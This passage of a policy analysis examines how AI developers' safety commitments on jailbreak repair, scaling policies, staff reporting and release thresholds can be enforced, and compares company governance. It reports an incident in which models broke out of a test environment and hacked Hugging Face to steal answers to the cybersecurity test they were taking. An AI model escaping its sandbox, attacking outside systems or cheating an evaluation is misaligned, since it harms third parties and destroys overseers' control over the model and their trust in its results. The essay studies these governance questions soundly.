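Under product liability, the hospital might not have to prove carelessness if it could show that the model was defective. But American courts have traditionally been reluctant to treat software and information as products. A court that did would still have to decide whether a safeguard is defective if someone deliberately and skilfully defeated it.

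Bills such as SB 3444, which OpenAI briefly supported, could block some of these claims. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Anthropic lobbied against the bill from the start and that a company spokesperson called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability".

Developers that sell shares must also tell investors about serious risks. In its filing for a public offering, Anthropic warned that the FTC investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models, and that it would probably continue to attract disproportionate government scrutiny. Investors who lost money because a company hid a serious jailbreak might be able to sue. But securities law only protects them from misleading statements, even if the product is unsafe, and a company can often comply with a general warning that people may get around its safeguards.

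A large customer can get an enforceable promise most directly by putting it in a contract. A bank or cloud company could ask the developer to patch serious jailbreaks within ten days, with a refund or a right to end the contract if the developer is late. The FTC also regards failure to perform a service promised by contract as potentially deceptive. But most customers have to accept standard terms, which for software usually exclude warranties and cap damages. Customers also may not want the clause, because a jailbreak mainly endangers other people, while the patch may block the customer's own work, as it did for programmers after June.

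### Who can declare a breach inside the company

An employee may know about an unfixed jailbreak months before any regulator does. Whether the employee's report leads to a fix depends on who receives it and who can overrule the executives.

Anthropic lets staff report breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer or the board. It forbids retaliation and does not use non-disparagement clauses that could discourage staff from raising safety concerns, according to the Future of Life Institute's 2025 comparison of frameworks. The route to the board is important because the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the main risk decisions with the chief executive, and so might have to investigate one of their own decisions. Anthropic expanded its reporting channels in February 2026, and staff can now also ask informally whether something might breach the policy,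 according to the update page for its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023). This could help an engineer who is worried about a slow patch but can't point to a broken rule.

In April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust gained the power to request an external review of a Risk Report and to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers, along with the right to regular briefings. It could use these powers to get an independent opinion on a weak safeguard, but not to order a patch or withdraw a model. Its strongest influence is indirect, through its role in choosing directors.

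OpenAI's leadership may reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice, but the board's Safety and Security Committee can reverse its decision or require a different course. OpenAI lets staff read summaries of the advisory group's test results and recommendations, within confidentiality limits, so they can notice when leadership ignores the group's advice. Staff can report suspected violations under the Raising Concerns Policy, and OpenAI promises to track and investigate each report.

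Other developers provide less. The entries below for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI describe their frameworks in 2025.

| Developer | Who decides on release | Who can overrule them | Staff reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board; some Risk Reports also need the Trust's approval | Anonymous reports to the officer or the board; ban on retaliation |
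| OpenAI | Company leadership | The board's Safety and Security Committee | Raising Concerns Policy |
| Google DeepMind | Internal councils review and approve the response when a model reaches an alert threshold | Not specified | None in the framework |
| Meta | A leadership team, whose members the framework does not identify | Not specified | None in the framework |
| xAI | Not clearly defined | No oversight body | Staff may tell government agencies about imminent threats to public safety |

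None of these arrangements gives an outsider the power to declare a breach. In 2025, OpenAI also had no written requirement to notify any outside body if tests showed that a model exceeded its limit for acceptable risk. Z.ai, a Chinese developer with no published framework, had a written policy of telling a regulator in that situation.

California law separately protects some staff who go to the authorities, but only when they report catastrophic risks. A staff member who believes a jailbreak is serious but not catastrophic must rely mainly on the company's own rules and on colleagues to apply them.

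### How well companies have kept their promises

There is little evidence on compliance. Since 2024, the Future of Life Institute has asked a panel of outside experts to grade developers' safety practices. In its summer 2026 index, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+ for risk assessment, a grade that indicates tests of uneven validity and little external input. Meta got a D+ and SpaceXAI a D-, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. These grades measure the quality of a company's practices rather than whether it keeps its promises, so a company that promises very little could keep every promise and still get a D.

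Anthropic has published one of the few detailed lists of a developer's own failures. Its October 2024 review found four shortfalls. One was the late round of evaluations described earlier, and the others were these:

| What went wrong | Anthropic's response |
|---|---|
| It replaced the test tasks named in the policy without updating the policy, which the wording could have required | It removed the ambiguity |
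| Some tests left out basic ways of getting a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers | It began tracking such gaps |
| It had not designed the tests in one area to prove that a model was a set margin below the danger level, so that a sixfold increase in scale would still be safe | It noted in the new policy that its methods could not give confident predictions of this kind |

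Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing four failures that outsiders would have had trouble finding. But it judged their seriousness itself, and concluded that all four posed minimal risk. In three cases it changed or clarified the policy's text, so admitting a breach can lead to a rule that is easier to meet. All four cases concern testing before release, so they don't show how quickly the company repairs safeguards afterwards.

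### The dispute over OpenAI's Critical threshold

In 2026, OpenAI has faced two public accusations of breaking its Preparedness Framework. Fortune (2026) reported the first in February. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with a High cyber rating, without the required safeguards against deceptive or uncontrolled behaviour by the model. The disagreement was largely about the framework's wording. OpenAI replied that the framework required these safeguards only when high cyber ability occurred "in conjunction with" the ability to work independently for long periods, which it said the model had not shown.

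The second followed an incident in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model broke out of a test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. They then hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …*, Nolan (2026) quotes several experts who thought the incident met the Critical threshold, at which OpenAI had promised to halt further development.

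The test described earlier, finding and exploiting unknown flaws, requires flaws "of all severity levels". A model can also reach Critical if, given only a general goal, it devises and carries out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target. Tyler Johnson, founder of the Midas Project, thought that on a plain reading the models had reached Critical, but he acknowledged that the flaws they used might not meet the severity requirement. That doubt does not affect the test about new attacks, which fits the incident better because nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI could still argue that the strategy was not new or that the target was not well enough protected.

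OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether the models had reached Critical. It promised a technical report after a review with outside advisers and oversight from the board's Safety and Security Committee.

In its August announcement about Astra, OpenAI said the model had taken no part in the Hugging Face attack. The company paused work that did not meet its new security rules. For two weeks, it also stopped reinforcement learning, a late stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 18 August. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), this was the first time the company had paused parts of its development over safety concerns. OpenAI estimated that its monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered.

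This step was costly, and no regulator is known to have ordered it, but it did not settle July's accusation. When OpenAI confirmed Astra's rating on 1 September, it called Astra the first model it had placed at that level, so it had not given the same rating to the unreleased model from the Hugging Face attack. Critics had no way to make it do so. The August pause was also partial, although the framework refers to halting further development. OpenAI could answer that the framework lets it resume work once it has specified adequate safeguards, and that it resumed only work that met them.

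Anthropic took a different position that month. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), it said that a pause on its most capable models would be unnecessary if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. Each company again decided for itself whether a pause was needed.

### Whether reputation and commercial pressure are enough

Developers have good commercial reasons to fix serious jailbreaks even if nobody can force them to. A cyberattack traced to a company's model could drive away customers, frighten investors and bring on stricter laws. OpenAI's pause is the best recent evidence that such pressure works, because the company accepted delays to its most important research. But OpenAI was also responding to legal and government pressure. By August, California law required it to follow its published framework, and the government had recently taken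 a competitor's model off the market.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave observe that Anthropic opened its cyber programme only after the export controls. The company kept its secrecy terms in biology, where it had the same reputation and many of the same customers, so reputation alone does not explain why it became more open about cyber jailbreaks.

This is a single case, and government pressure is not the only possible explanation. Fable 5 had been on general release for only three days when Lutnick's letter arrived, so Anthropic may have planned a cyber programme but not yet had time to open it. Still, the company had built the release around its cyber safeguards, so it had foreseen that people would try to get around them and could have opened the programme on launch day.

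Commercial pressure can also work against a repair. Developers receive complaints every day from customers whose ordinary work a classifier has blocked, but customers rarely notice the attacks it prevents. Most of the people whom a stricter classifier protects don't know that it exists. Reputational pressure is likely to be strongest for a dramatic, public flaw and weakest for one that only the company and a researcher under an NDA know about.

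### Whether penalties discourage promises

Stronger enforcement could backfire if companies respond by promising less and recording less. SB 53 already gives them a reason to replace deadlines like "within seven days" with vague terms like "as appropriate", and deception law adds to that incentive. An acknowledged jailbreak report could also be used as evidence against them in a negligence suit, which gives them a reason to keep fewer records.

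The timing of Anthropic's rewrite fits this concern, but nothing the company has published shows that fear of penalties influenced the change. Version 3.0 of its policy, which dropped the rapid-remediation requirement, took effect on 24 February 2026, less than two months after California began to penalise developers for breaking their frameworks. Anthropic gave competition as its main reason for the change, and it keeps its legal compliance documents separate from the policy.

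Legislators can reduce both problems without giving up penalties. If the law itself sets a minimum duty to investigate and repair serious jailbreaks, a company can't escape it by writing a vaguer framework. Requiring records would also make it risky to destroy them or avoid creating them. The EU's Code of Practice already requires signatories to document their main risk decisions and the reasons for them, keep the documents for at least ten years and give them to the AI Office on request, according to the Future of Life Institute's summary. A law could also treat a prompt, tested repair as evidence of reasonable care, which would give developers a reason to acknowledge reports and record when they fixed the flaws.
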